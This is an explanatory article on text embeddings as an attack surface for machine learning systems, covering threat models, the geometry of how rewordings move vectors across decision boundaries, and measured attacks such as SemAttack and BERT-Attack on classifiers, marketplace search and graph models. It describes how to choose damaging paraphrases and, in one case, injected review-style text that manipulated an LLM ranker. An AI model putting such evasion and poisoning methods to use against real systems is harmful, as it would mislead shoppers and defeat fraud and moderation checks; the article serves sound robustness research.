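# Language-model text features as an attack surface for machine learning systems

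## How predictive systems use text embeddings, and who can change them

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a piece of text. Embeddings let software that works only on numbers handle text. For example, a shop's search engine can compare a query with millions of product pages by comparing their embeddings, and a fraud detector can learn which embeddings tend to belong to fake offers. In these systems, a language model turns the text into numbers, and another model, often a much smaller one, makes its prediction from the numbers alone. Anyone who can edit the text can therefore change the numbers used to make the prediction. This makes the text part of the system's attack surface, the set of inputs through which an adversary can influence it.

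### One product page, step by step

Suppose a seller on an online marketplace writes "Steel water bottle, keeps drinks cold for a day". The marketplace passes this text, t, to an encoder φ, a language model that produces the embedding h = φ(t). A downstream model g takes h and returns a prediction g(h), such as a product category, a fraud score or a place in the search results. The whole system computes g(φ(t)), and the seller controls t.

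Google's open encoder EmbeddingGemma 2 is a convenient example of φ. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. Twenty-four layers then update these vectors, and in each layer a token's vector can draw on the vectors of all the other tokens, before and after it. The model averages the resulting vectors (mean pooling) and applies one linear map to the average, which gives 768 numbers however long the text is. It then rescales these numbers so that the vector has length 1.

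Because of this mixing and averaging, each number in h depends on many words. If the seller changes "bottle" to "flask", all 768 numbers will usually shift, most of them slightly.

To compare two embeddings a and b, systems mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of safety classifiers built on embeddings, points out that cosine similarity equals a · b when both vectors have length 1. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

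Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors because embedding models are trained to produce them. Schechter Vera and colleagues did much of this training with a contrastive objective, which raises the cosine similarity between a query and a passage that answers it, relative to the query's similarity to other passages. This creates a strong tendency but doesn't guarantee that a paraphrase's vector will be close to the original's. The attacks in this field look for paraphrases whose vectors are farther away.

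Many builders keep φ fixed. They take an existing encoder, compute the embeddings of all their texts once, store them and train only g, which takes little compute. Others train the encoder further on their own data. According to *Retail Product Search* (2026), engineers at the American retailer Target did this for its live product search, starting from a small public encoder, e5-small-v2, and using labels derived from shoppers' behaviour. Queries and products each get a vector of 384 numbers. The difference matters to an attacker, who can run a fixed public encoder on a laptop and get exactly the embeddings the marketplace uses. If the encoder has been retrained, the public version computes a related but different function.

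### What older text features did with an unknown word

Before language models, most systems used shallow features, and many still do. The simplest is the bag-of-words, which scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, the manual of a widely used programming library, explains with a toy example. The software collects every word in the training texts, gives each word a column, and represents a text by how often each word occurs in it. TF-IDF, a refinement, multiplies each count by a weight that shrinks as the word becomes more common across documents. In the library's default version the weight of a word w is

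idf(w) = log((1 + n) / (1 + df(w))) + 1

where n is the number of documents and df(w) the number that contain w.

Both methods ignore words that the training texts did not contain. For example, after scikit-learn builds a nine-word vocabulary from four short sentences, it converts "Something completely new." into nine zeros. Both methods also ignore word order, so "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" have identical vectors.

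The seller changes nothing by adding "flask" to the page if no training page contained the word. Replacing "bottle" with "flask" has an effect only because the count for "bottle" falls by one. An encoder, by contrast, responds to some extent to every word and to word order, which gives an attacker more ways to change the output. It may also make the system steadier, because an encoder that places "flask" close to "bottle" could move h very little when the same replacement removes the most informative entry from the word count. It isn't obvious in advance which effect is larger, and the measurements are mixed.

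### Three kinds of system

The simplest systems that use embeddings are classifiers and search engines. In a simple classifier, g computes a weighted sum of the entries of h, using learned weights, and compares it with a threshold. In product search, g ranks every product by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the query's. *SIA* (2026), a paper on language models for shop search, describes how the field moved from keyword matching, such as TF-IDF, to semantic matching. Often the system uses embeddings only to make a first selection. *From Unstructured to Structured* (2026) reports that at one large e-commerce service, an in-house embedding model selects 50 to 80 products similar to a given one, and a language model then ranks them. A product left out of the first selection is never ranked, however good its page is.

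Image systems use text vectors too. Models such as CLIP have one encoder for pictures and one for text, and their makers train both on captioned pictures so that the two kinds of vector share one space. To label a photograph, the operator writes a short phrase for each possible label, encodes the phrases, and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. Newer encoders handle both kinds of input in a single model. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's model on MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Given a caption, the model ranked the right photograph first 62.9% of the time. All these systems compare image vectors with text vectors, so changing a caption or label can change the outcome even when the image stays the same.

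The remaining setting is a text-attributed graph, a network in which each node v has a text t_v, such as products linked by joint purchases or papers linked by citations. The encoder turns each text into a vector φ(t_v). A graph neural network (GNN) then combines a node's vector with those of its neighbours, a procedure called message passing, to predict something about the node. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) uses a sample of Amazon's co-purchase network with 12,011 products and 21,987 links, where the task is to sort each product into one of 47 categories. In such a system, a seller's wording for one product can also affect the predictions for neighbouring products.

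### What is new about this surface

Text attacks on machine learning systems are older than language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, traces attacks on the training of spam filters back to 2008. Even then, attackers didn't have to break into anything, because they could submit text through ordinary channels, as sellers do on a marketplace. Embeddings have extended this access to systems that used to have little to do with prose, such as image labellers.

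They have also made the most complicated part of the system available for inspection. Ma, Wang and Yan used seven language models to build node features. Anyone can download five of them, which range from Microsoft's DeBERTa-base, with 140 million parameters, to two models with 7 billion. OpenAI offers the other two through a paid interface. EmbeddingGemma 2 needs only 271 million parameters when it handles text alone. An attacker with a downloaded model can test how thousands of rewordings change h without sending the marketplace any suspicious requests. Even when an encoder is closed, there may be an open model that approximates it. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 partly to reproduce the vectors of the larger Gemini Embedding 2, by penalising the squared distance between the two models' outputs. How reliably an edit found on the open model would work on the closed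 one would have to be measured, but an attacker is clearly better off starting with the open model than with no model at all.

One encoder serves many systems. Shanbhogue and colleagues present theirs as suitable, without further adjustment, for search, recommendation, classification and clustering. If a marketplace computes h once and feeds it to its search engine, category classifier and fraud detector, one edit to the text changes the input to all three. It may not change all three predictions, because each downstream model has its own decision boundaries. Still, many unrelated companies share any weakness in a popular encoder, and retraining only g does not remove it.

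### The attacker: goal, access, timing and budget

A claim that a system is robust means little without a description of the attacker. Researchers call this description a threat model, and for text features four things matter.

A targeted attack tries to change particular predictions. The seller may want the bottle to appear on the first page of results or, in Ma, Wang and Yan's example, want a fraudulent listing to pass as legitimate. A global attack tries to lower the accuracy of the whole system, which would suit a saboteur or a competitor better than a seller.

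Access means what the attacker knows and can observe. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. This assumption is rarely realistic, but it tests the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, and one of their examples is an attacker who knows the feature representation. The seller is in this position when the encoder is public and the downstream model is private, because the seller can compute φ but not g.

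Papers define "grey-box" differently. The grey-box attacker in Ma, Wang and Yan has the full graph, all the texts and some of the correct labels, but doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters. Our seller might be in the opposite position, with a local copy of the encoder but no knowledge of other sellers' internal data.

Evasion means changing inputs after training, and poisoning means changing the training data. A seller who rewrites a page for a search engine already in use commits evasion. If the marketplace later retrains its category classifier on current listings, the same page poisons the classifier. When the encoder φ is fixed, one edit can both evade φ and poison the model g trained on its embeddings. Ma, Wang and Yan used evasion techniques to alter texts against language models they left unchanged, then trained graph networks on the resulting embeddings.

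An attacker's budget limits how many words they may change in a text, how many texts they may change, and how many queries they may send. Usually they must also preserve the text's meaning, which is a natural condition for a seller because shoppers still have to recognise the product. Ownership is another limit. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026) argue in *GRAPHTEXTACK* that many published attacks assume too much, because real adversaries can add products, user profiles or documents but cannot rewrite other people's records. That seems right for a marketplace, though sellers can normally also edit their own pages whenever they like. Experiments that alter texts belonging to many owners therefore test a stronger attacker than any single seller.

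*SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a case close to the seller's. The experimenters appended a passage in the style of an enthusiastic customer review to a listing for an engine hose that ranked tenth for a query. An automated procedure had written the passage in three rounds. The listing rose to first place, but a detector built for such passages then flagged it and returned it to tenth. The ranker was a language model that read the text directly, without an embedding, so the case is no evidence about φ or g. It does illustrate the motive and the means realistically, because the experimenters changed only one listing and did so only by adding ordinary prose.

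### Two measures of damage

The attack success rate is the share of attacked, originally correct predictions that become wrong. The relative drop in accuracy compares the whole system before and after. Ma, Wang and Yan define it as

(accuracy without attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy without attack

Attack success rate and the relative drop in accuracy can differ greatly for the same attack. Suppose a marketplace's classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 listings right, an accuracy of 90%. Dishonest sellers then reword 200 of the correctly classified listings, and the classifier gets 160 of them wrong. The attack success rate is 160 / 200 = 80%. The classifier now gets 8,840 listings right, so its accuracy is 88.4% and the relative drop is (90 − 88.4) / 90, or about 1.8%. An engineer who watches only overall accuracy might mistake this drop for ordinary variation.

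The two measures differ because the sellers attacked so few listings. If they had reworded all 9,000 with the same success rate, and the 1,000 wrong predictions had stayed wrong, accuracy would have fallen to 18% and both measures would have been 80%. The relative drop can also be negative. Ma, Wang and Yan found several cases in which a graph network trained on altered texts did slightly better than one trained on the originals. The success rate cannot capture such gains because it counts only predictions that were right to begin with.

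The meaning of a low number therefore depends on which inputs it covers. When Ma, Wang and Yan tested altered texts, they measured accuracy over the full test set, and most of the drops were small. This suggests that the average product is little affected, but it doesn't show how much a seller could change the prediction for one chosen product by working on its page alone.

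## How a change of wording moves an embedding and flips a prediction

A prediction flips when an edit moves the text's vector across a decision boundary of the downstream model. Whether this happens depends on how far and in which direction the vector shifts, and on how close to the boundary it started.

### From one changed word to a new vector

Suppose the seller from the previous section replaces "bottle" with "flask" in "Steel water bottle, keeps drinks cold for a day". A common word is usually one token, but a rarer synonym may be split into two or three, so the edit can also change the number of tokens. The other words, such as "steel", "drinks" and "cold", still enter the first layer with the same vectors as before.

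Attention spreads the change. In simplified form, an attention layer updates the vector x_i of each token by adding a weighted sum over all the tokens:

x_i ← x_i + Σ_j a_ij V x_j

V is a learned matrix, and the weights a_ij, which sum to 1 for each i, depend on how well the vectors of tokens i and j match. Replacing "bottle" changes one of the x_j and also the weights. The token "cold" therefore receives a slightly different sum, which affects the sums for other tokens in the next layer. After a few layers, every token's vector differs from what it was with the original wording.

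Pooling then reduces the token vectors to one. As Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, BERT-style encoders usually use the mean of the token vectors or the vector of a marker at the start of the text. Decoder models, which were built to generate text and let each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, usually use the mean or the last token's vector. With last-token pooling, a change in the middle of the text can reach the embedding only through attention.

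The displacement is the difference between the two embeddings:

δ = φ(t′) − φ(t)

If both embeddings have length 1, the length of δ and their cosine similarity carry the same information:

‖δ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(φ(t′), φ(t))

For example, a cosine of 0.98 means a displacement δ of length 0.2. But the prediction depends on the direction of δ, which the cosine does not measure.

### When a displacement flips a prediction

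A linear classifier computes a score s(h) = w · h + b and predicts, for example, "kitchenware" if the score is positive and "sports equipment" if it is negative. Dividing w and b by the length of w changes no prediction, so we can assume w has length 1. The absolute value of the score is then the margin m, the distance from h to the boundary.

Suppose the page scores s(h) = m > 0. After the edit, the score is

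s(h + δ) = w · h + b + w · δ = m + w · δ

The prediction flips when −w · δ > m. The left side is the component of δ towards the boundary, and it equals ‖δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ and the shortest path to the boundary. The condition is therefore

‖δ‖ cos θ > m

A displacement shorter than the margin can't flip the prediction, and a much longer one might not either if it runs parallel to the boundary.

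The same reasoning applies to classifiers with more than two classes, where the relevant direction is the difference between the weight vectors of the two competing classes. It also applies to search. If the seller's page has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a query q and the product above it has 0.74, the page moves up when q · δ exceeds 0.03.

The margin depends as much on the downstream model as on the text. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) kept the embeddings, the data and the training method fixed and varied only the classifier's starting weights. This moved the decision boundary, which changed how easily a search could find inputs with a different prediction. Distance to the boundary explained much more of this variation than accuracy did. Two classifiers with the same accuracy on the same embeddings may therefore differ in how easily a seller can flip their predictions.

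### A limit on the displacement, and where it fails

In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) state a limit on how far a few synonyms can move an embedding. They use it to explain why an attack on text-attributed graphs leaves the texts' embeddings almost unchanged. They don't prove the limit, but it is easy to prove if the embedding is a plain average.

Suppose a text has n tokens, each with a vector v_i of length 1, and h is the average of these vectors. An attacker replaces a share ρ of the tokens, and each new vector v_i′ has a cosine of at least γ with the old one. The tokens that stay cancel out of the difference, which leaves

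δ = (1/n) Σ (v_i′ − v_i), summed over the ρn replaced tokens

Each term in the sum has length at most √(2(1 − γ)), by the relation between cosine and distance given above. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so

‖δ‖ ≤ ρ √(2(1 − γ))

If h and h′ both have length 1, it follows that cos(h′, h) ≥ 1 − ρ²(1 − γ).

For example, replacing a tenth of the tokens (ρ = 0.1) with close synonyms (γ = 0.8) causes a displacement of at most 0.063 and keeps the cosine at or above 0.998. The displacement reaches this limit only if all the replacements shift the embedding in the same direction. If ten replacements in a text of 100 tokens shifted it in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, leaving a displacement of about 0.02.

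Real encoders break the assumptions behind this limit. The most serious problem is attention, which lets a replaced word change the vectors of the tokens around it, so the unchanged tokens don't cancel when one embedding is subtracted from the other. If nine tenths of the tokens keep their wording but each of their vectors moves by 0.1 in a common direction, they add 0.09 to the displacement, which is more than the limit allows for the replaced words. Last-token pooling doesn't average over tokens, so the share ρ no longer limits the displacement.

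Rescaling the average to length 1 can also enlarge the displacement. An average of vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. If the average has length 0.5 before and after the edit, rescaling can double the displacement, from 0.063 to 0.126. This may matter less in some newer encoders. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that in versions of Meta's Llama model where every token can draw on the tokens on both sides, words from the same sentence converged towards similar vectors in the deeper layers. The average of similar vectors is nearly as long as the vectors themselves. But the same finding is evidence against treating token vectors as independent, since each evidently carries a good deal of information about the whole sentence.

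Fan and colleagues' measurements provide a rough test of the limit. They allowed their attack to change up to 30% of a text and used BERT to compare the embeddings before and after. With ρ = 0.3 and γ = 0.8, the limit guarantees a cosine of at least 0.982. The average they measured was 0.955 on Cora and 0.960 on Citeseer, two collections of research papers linked by citations. These cosines correspond to displacements of about 0.3, almost five times the 0.063 of the example. Either the replacement words had a similarity of about 0.5 or less to the originals, or the limit failed. We can't tell which, because the paper gives no value for γ. The limit is also very loose when ρ = 0.3, since it guarantees a cosine of 0.91 even for replacements that have nothing in common with the originals. It is best treated as a statement about averages of fixed word vectors, and as a rule of thumb for anything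 else.

### Stable on average, weak in the worst case

Even a displacement within the limit can flip the prediction. Suppose the embedding of the seller's page lies 0.05 from the boundary, and swapping in a few synonyms moves it by 0.063. The prediction flips if the displacement δ points within about 38 degrees of the shortest path to the boundary, even though the embeddings before and after the change have a cosine similarity of 0.998.

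A random displacement of the same length would almost certainly do nothing. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, the squares of the components of δ along 1,024 perpendicular directions add up to ‖δ‖². If no direction is special, the typical component along any one of them is

‖δ‖ / √1024 = 0.063 / 32 ≈ 0.002

This is 25 times too small to cross the margin. Even if the seller tried 1,000 random displacements, the best one would move the embedding only about 0.006 towards the boundary.

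This is why a system can look very steady when tested with arbitrary rewordings and still fail against a chosen one. Such a test measures an average effect, something like the 0.002, while an attacker who can choose the direction of the displacement can reach up to 0.063.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* seems to contradict this, because random noise alone ruined its classifier, but the noise was much larger than the abstract suggests. The paper trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from their embeddings, then added Gaussian noise to the embeddings. At a noise level of σ = 0.02, the ROC-AUC (the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one) fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The abstract equates this noise with a turn of about 1 degree. But σ applies to each coordinate separately, so in 896 dimensions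 the noise vector has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6 and turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, far more than a few synonyms do in the example above.

The paper also reports that the classifier's performance collapsed when the experimenters added one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector shifts every score by nearly the same amount and should leave the ranking of the comments, and therefore the ROC-AUC, almost unchanged. Unless others reproduce the result, it provides little evidence about the effect of small changes of wording.

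### Wording changes are not random directions

Wording changes don't behave like random noise, so the calculation with random directions should not reassure a marketplace. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) compares a vision-language model's text embeddings of "X" and "not X" for many concepts X. Adding "not" moved the embedding by 31% of its length. The displacements for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.62, whereas random displacements in a space of several hundred dimensions would have cosines close to 0. The same small edit therefore moves many different texts in similar directions. An attacker who finds such a direction on one text can expect it to recur on others, and if it lies close to a classifier's w, the edit will move many texts towards the same boundary.

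*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) examines how well paraphrases line up with the directions that classifiers use. It uses two encoders. The target is FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral and ends in a linear layer. A separate Sentence-BERT encoder measures changes in meaning, and an attacker can use only rewordings that move the Sentence-BERT vector by at most a budget η.

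For small changes, one can approximate both encoders by linear maps. Let u describe a small change of wording, which moves the target's vector by J_M u and the judge's by J_P u. Under the budget, the farthest that the target's vector can move in any direction is η√λ*, where λ* is the largest possible ratio ‖J_M u‖² / ‖J_P u‖². The farthest it can move along the classifier's direction w is η√Σ_w, where

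Σ_w = wᵀ J_M (J_Pᵀ J_P)⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

In this approximation a flip is possible exactly when η√Σ_w > m. This is the earlier condition with the best available displacement put in.

The experimenters computed both quantities for 190 sentences that FinBERT labelled correctly, then repeated the computation with real paraphrases for 185 of them. With paraphrases, the median ratio of λ* to Σ_w was about 30. These are squared distances, so FinBERT's vector could move roughly five times as far in its most movable direction as along w. With continuous blends of tokens instead of paraphrases, the factor was about eleven. The classifier's direction is thus far from the direction in which rewording moves the vector most, and a limit based on total displacement would greatly overstate the danger.

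It is less clear whether paraphrases favour the classifier's direction at all. The typical sentence had 35 usable paraphrases, and FinBERT's vectors have 768 dimensions. With those numbers, an attacker who could freely combine 35 equally long displacements in random directions would also get a factor of about five. The factor is smaller for real paraphrases than for token blends, which suggests a mild tilt towards w, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note, but no strong alignment.

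The flip condition ranked sentences well. The ratio m/√Σ_w, the smallest budget at which the approximation predicts a flip, reached an AUC of 0.91 in predicting which sentences had a paraphrase within the median budget that changed FinBERT's label. It was much worse at predicting the budget an attacker would need. At the largest budget, the approximation predicted that 97% of the sentences could be flipped, but the paraphrases flipped only 39%. Some of the gap arises because the linear approximation exaggerates larger movements. The rest comes from the search, which flipped 11% of the sentences with four paraphrases each and 31% with 25. Failing to flip a sentence in 35 attempts is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

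An attack's success also depends on which words it changes. Fan and colleagues ran a text-only version of their attack on Cora with Sentence-BERT embeddings. It succeeded on 66% of its targets when it changed the words that contributed most to the prediction, and on 30% when it changed randomly selected words, with the same cap on the share of changed words.

### When the meaning changes and the vector hardly moves

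So far the problem has been over-sensitivity, in which the embedding moves too far even though the meaning stays the same. The opposite failure is under-sensitivity, in which the meaning changes but the embedding moves too little. If a toy seller deletes "not" from "not suitable for children under three", the meaning reverses, but a system that compares embeddings may treat the old and new pages as near duplicates because most of the words are the same.

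Researchers have found this failure in many encoders. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" as a typical pair with high cosine similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tests whether a sentence is much closer to one that agrees with it than to one that negates it, and most of the general-purpose embedding models in the study failed. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) uses the encoder GTE-large-en-v1.5 to compare a reference answer with several other texts. The negation of the reference answer ranked second in similarity, behind only the conclusion of the answer being evaluated. This is only one example, but automatic grading relies on this kind of comparison.

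*The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports more detailed measurements from CLAP and the newer WAVE-7B, two models that embed text and audio recordings in a shared space. In both models, a negated request was at least as close to its affirmative counterpart as to a paraphrase of itself. Swapping which sound was negated, as in changing "a dog but no rain" to "rain but no dog", gave a cosine similarity between the two versions of 0.70 for CLAP and 0.90 for WAVE-7B. Replacing the sounds with others lowered the similarity for CLAP to 0.58. The embeddings therefore mostly encode which sounds the text mentions, and only weakly encode which of them it excludes.

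This test is close to a swap of roles, such as "the buyer sued the seller" and "the seller sued the buyer". Such a swap changes a language model's vector but not a bag-of-words vector, though the 0.90 for WAVE-7B suggests the movement can be small compared with the change in meaning. The larger, newer model was the less sensitive of the two here, so newer encoders don't necessarily do better.

A small displacement can still carry useful information. The 31% displacement in *Similarity Is Not Logic* corresponds to a cosine of about 0.95 between "X" and "not X", which a threshold on similarity would probably accept. But scoring images by the direction of the displacement alone ranked images without the concept above images with it, with an AUC of 0.70. A classifier whose w lay along this direction could easily pick up the negation, because 0.31 is large compared with a margin of 0.05. The weakness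 comes largely from using the cosine, which gives this direction no more weight than any other. Further training can also enlarge the displacement. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes an encoder improved by training on contrasting sentences written by a language model.

Under-sensitivity gives an attacker a different opportunity from over-sensitivity. After a moderator approves a page, the toy seller can reword it to mean the opposite while its embedding stays within the approved range.

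### Uneven spaces and what a cosine of 0.8 means

All the cosines in this section depend on how an encoder spreads its vectors. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine close to 0, with typical deviations of about 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.036 when d is 768. Real encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports that Sentence-BERT gives average cosines of 0.3 to 0.5 between arbitrary pairs of texts. For Microsoft's DeBERTa without further training, the averages were extremely high.

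Tacheny (2026) shows in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* how much this matters for thresholds. He ran six widely used encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. For each encoder, the table gives the share of pairs whose cosine reached 0.8 and the share of those pairs that people also rated at least 0.8.

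| Encoder | Rank correlation with human ratings | Pairs with cosine of at least 0.8 | Of these, rated at least 0.8 by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, and e5-base, whose embeddings are among the most crowded, ranked them best, but the encoders differ in scale. The average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 ranged from 0.189 to 0.763, depending on the encoder. A marketplace that treats a cosine of 0.8 as proof that a seller's edit kept the meaning would be strict if it used all-mpnet and would accept almost any edit if it used gte-base.

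Tacheny leaves the embeddings unchanged and maps each encoder's cosine onto the human rating scale, using an increasing function fitted on other rated pairs. After this calibration, 79% to 86% of the pairs that scored at least 0.8 also had a human rating that high, whichever encoder he used. The function never reverses the order of two pairs, so it can correct a threshold but not a ranking. If an encoder places a negated sentence closer to the original than a paraphrase, it will still do so after calibration.

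Crowding also makes a given displacement larger relative to the distance between unrelated texts. If two unrelated texts typically have a cosine of 0.4, they lie about 1.1 apart, and a displacement of 0.3 covers roughly a quarter of that distance. If they typically have a cosine of 0.9, they lie only 0.45 apart, and the same displacement covers two thirds of it. The cosines of 0.955 and 0.960 that Fan and colleagues measured come from BERT, an encoder known for its crowded vectors, so the rewritten texts may have moved further, relative to other texts, than the same cosines would mean in a less crowded encoder. Comparing margins across encoders also requires accounting for how spread out each encoder's vectors are.

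The crowding is uneven across coordinates. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes how a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the cosine. On crowded encoders, measures that compare the ranks of the coordinates rather than their sizes did better. This could also matter for attacks, because an edit that changes only the smaller coordinates would barely affect the cosine but would shift the output of a linear classifier with large weights on those coordinates.

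Crowding in the embedding space seems to be a useful warning sign that a model is vulnerable to changes in wording, though it is probably not the cause. Li and colleagues found that, across search models, the average cosine between pairs of texts was the clearest indicator of how much changes to individual words would hurt. But when they trained a model to spread its vectors more evenly, its robustness did not consistently improve.

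## Tests on text classifiers, search engines and recommenders

If the geometry described in the previous section is right, an attacker who searches for a damaging wording should do much better than one who edits at random. Researchers have tested this on classifiers, search engines, recommenders and stock predictors. The results depend on the size of the edit and on what the attacker can observe, and they are hard to interpret unless someone checked that the edited text kept its meaning.

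### Characters, words and sentences

DeepWordBug (Gao and colleagues, 2018) is a black-box attack that introduces typing errors, such as changing the seller's "bottle" to "botlte". It uses only the model's scores to rank the words by their influence, then misspells the most influential ones until the prediction changes. It limits the number of character edits but does not directly check whether the meaning has changed. *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied DeepWordBug to product titles with a limit of 30 edits, which is loose for titles that often have about 40 characters.

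BERT-Attack, from 2020, replaces whole words and also needs only the target model's scores. BERT, which can predict a missing word from its context, proposes replacements, and the attacker keeps those that damage the target model's prediction most. A separate sentence encoder must rate the new text as similar enough to the old one. This check is weak because BERT can propose a word with the opposite meaning, and encoders often place opposite statements close together, as the previous section showed. In "keeps drinks cold", for example, BERT could well propose "hot". Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *SemAttack* that BERT-Attack changed some words to their antonyms. TextFooler, a similar attack from 2020, takes its candidates from fixed word vectors and also checks the part of speech.

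SemAttack takes candidate replacements for a word from misspellings, synonyms in the lexical database WordNet, and words whose BERT vectors are close to the original word's vector in the same context. For example, the words close to "experienced" include "skilled" and "trained" in "experienced sales rep", but "encountered" and "saw" in "what I've experienced here".

The attacker in SemAttack's white-box version can use the classifier's gradients, which show how small changes in the word vectors would change its scores. The method adds a displacement e to the word vectors and searches for the e that minimises

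L(e) = ‖e‖ + c · g(x′)

where x′ is the edited text, c is a weight, and

g(x′) = max( f_y(x′) − max_{i≠y} f_i(x′), −κ )

Here f_i is the classifier's score for label i, and y is the correct label. The difference inside g is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. When it falls below zero, the prediction is wrong, and κ sets how far below zero the search tries to push it. After each step, the method replaces each word with the candidate closest to its shifted vector. Since the first term keeps e small, most words stay as they are.

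MAYA, which Chen, Su and Wei published in 2021, works on sentences as well as words. It guides the attack with behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to imitate the choices of another procedure. Meaning is harder to preserve when whole sentences change. A paraphrase may share few words with the original, so neither a list of synonyms nor a limit on character edits is much use. The remaining checks are human readers and a sentence encoder's similarity score, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

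### Fine-tuned classifiers and fixed encoders

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, training the encoder and classifier together, to predict the one-to-five-star ratings of Yelp reviews. Using all three sources of candidate replacements, SemAttack changed 4.3% of the words and made the model misrate 97.6% of the reviews. In one example, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" changed the predicted rating from one star to five.

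The 97.6% seems to cover all the reviews, including those the classifier already got wrong, since the paper also states that accuracy fell from 70.6% to 2.4%. The attack success rate defined at the start counts only originally correct predictions. If the reviews that were already wrong stayed wrong, that rate was (70.6 − 2.4) / 70.6, or about 97%. The difference is much larger for the weaker attacks. Misspellings alone gave wrong ratings for 42.4% of the reviews, but their success rate was only about 18%. Contextual BERT neighbours alone had a success rate of about 88%. Wording changes were far more damaging to this classifier than character noise.

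For SemAttack, unlike most methods here, human annotators checked whether the altered text kept its meaning. They saw 50 original and 50 altered Yelp reviews, each with the correct label and the wrong label that the attack aimed for, such as the most opposite sentiment. They chose the correct label for 95.6% of the originals and 93.9% of the altered reviews. This is good evidence that the reviews kept their general sentiment, but weaker evidence that they kept their exact meaning, because annotators would still choose the correct label for a review that had drifted from one star to two.

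A fixed encoder with a separately trained classifier might be either more or less vulnerable than a fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning pushes texts with different labels apart, which should enlarge the margins, but it may also make the encoder more sensitive to the words that decide the label. Fan and colleagues' text-only attack succeeded on 66% of its targets. It comes closer to the fixed-encoder case because it used Sentence-BERT embeddings, though the system it attacked was built for graphs. Search engines offer a larger test of fixed encoders because many work without a trained classifier.

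### Random changes to search queries

A dense retriever is a search model that ranks documents by embedding similarity, like the product search described earlier. In April 2026, Li and colleagues tested eight published dense retrievers without further training. Two are older BERT-style encoders, Contriever (110 million parameters) and BGE-M3 (561 million). The other six are large language models converted into encoders, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Of these, Qwen3, Linq and GTE are general-purpose, while ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed specialise in queries that require reasoning.

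The study measures search quality by nDCG@10, the normalised discounted cumulative gain of the first ten results. A relevant document earns more the higher it ranks. If r_i is the relevance of the document in position i, then

DCG@10 = Σ r_i / log₂(i + 1), summed over positions 1 to 10

nDCG@10 divides a ranking's score by the highest score that any ordering could reach, so it lies between 0 and 1. If a query has a single relevant page, nDCG@10 is 1 when that page comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.5 when third, 0.29 when tenth and 0 when lower. Papers often multiply these scores by 100. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with short queries, GTE scored 46.0 and Contriever 40.7 before any changes.

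Li and colleagues then altered the queries in five ways and reported the share of nDCG@10 that each model lost:

- Misspelling one keyword, as in "paryt" for "party".
- Swapping two words.
- Replacing one word with a synonym.
- Paraphrasing the query, either by translating it into another language and back or with a language model trained to paraphrase.
- Removing words such as "the" and "does", which leaves a keyword search such as "donkey talk bible".

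The software made these changes at random, using five random seeds, so the results measure average sensitivity rather than the worst case. The study also did not report any human check that the changes preserved meaning. Its example of a synonym replacement turns "when did the apple iphone se come out" into "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which is ungrammatical.

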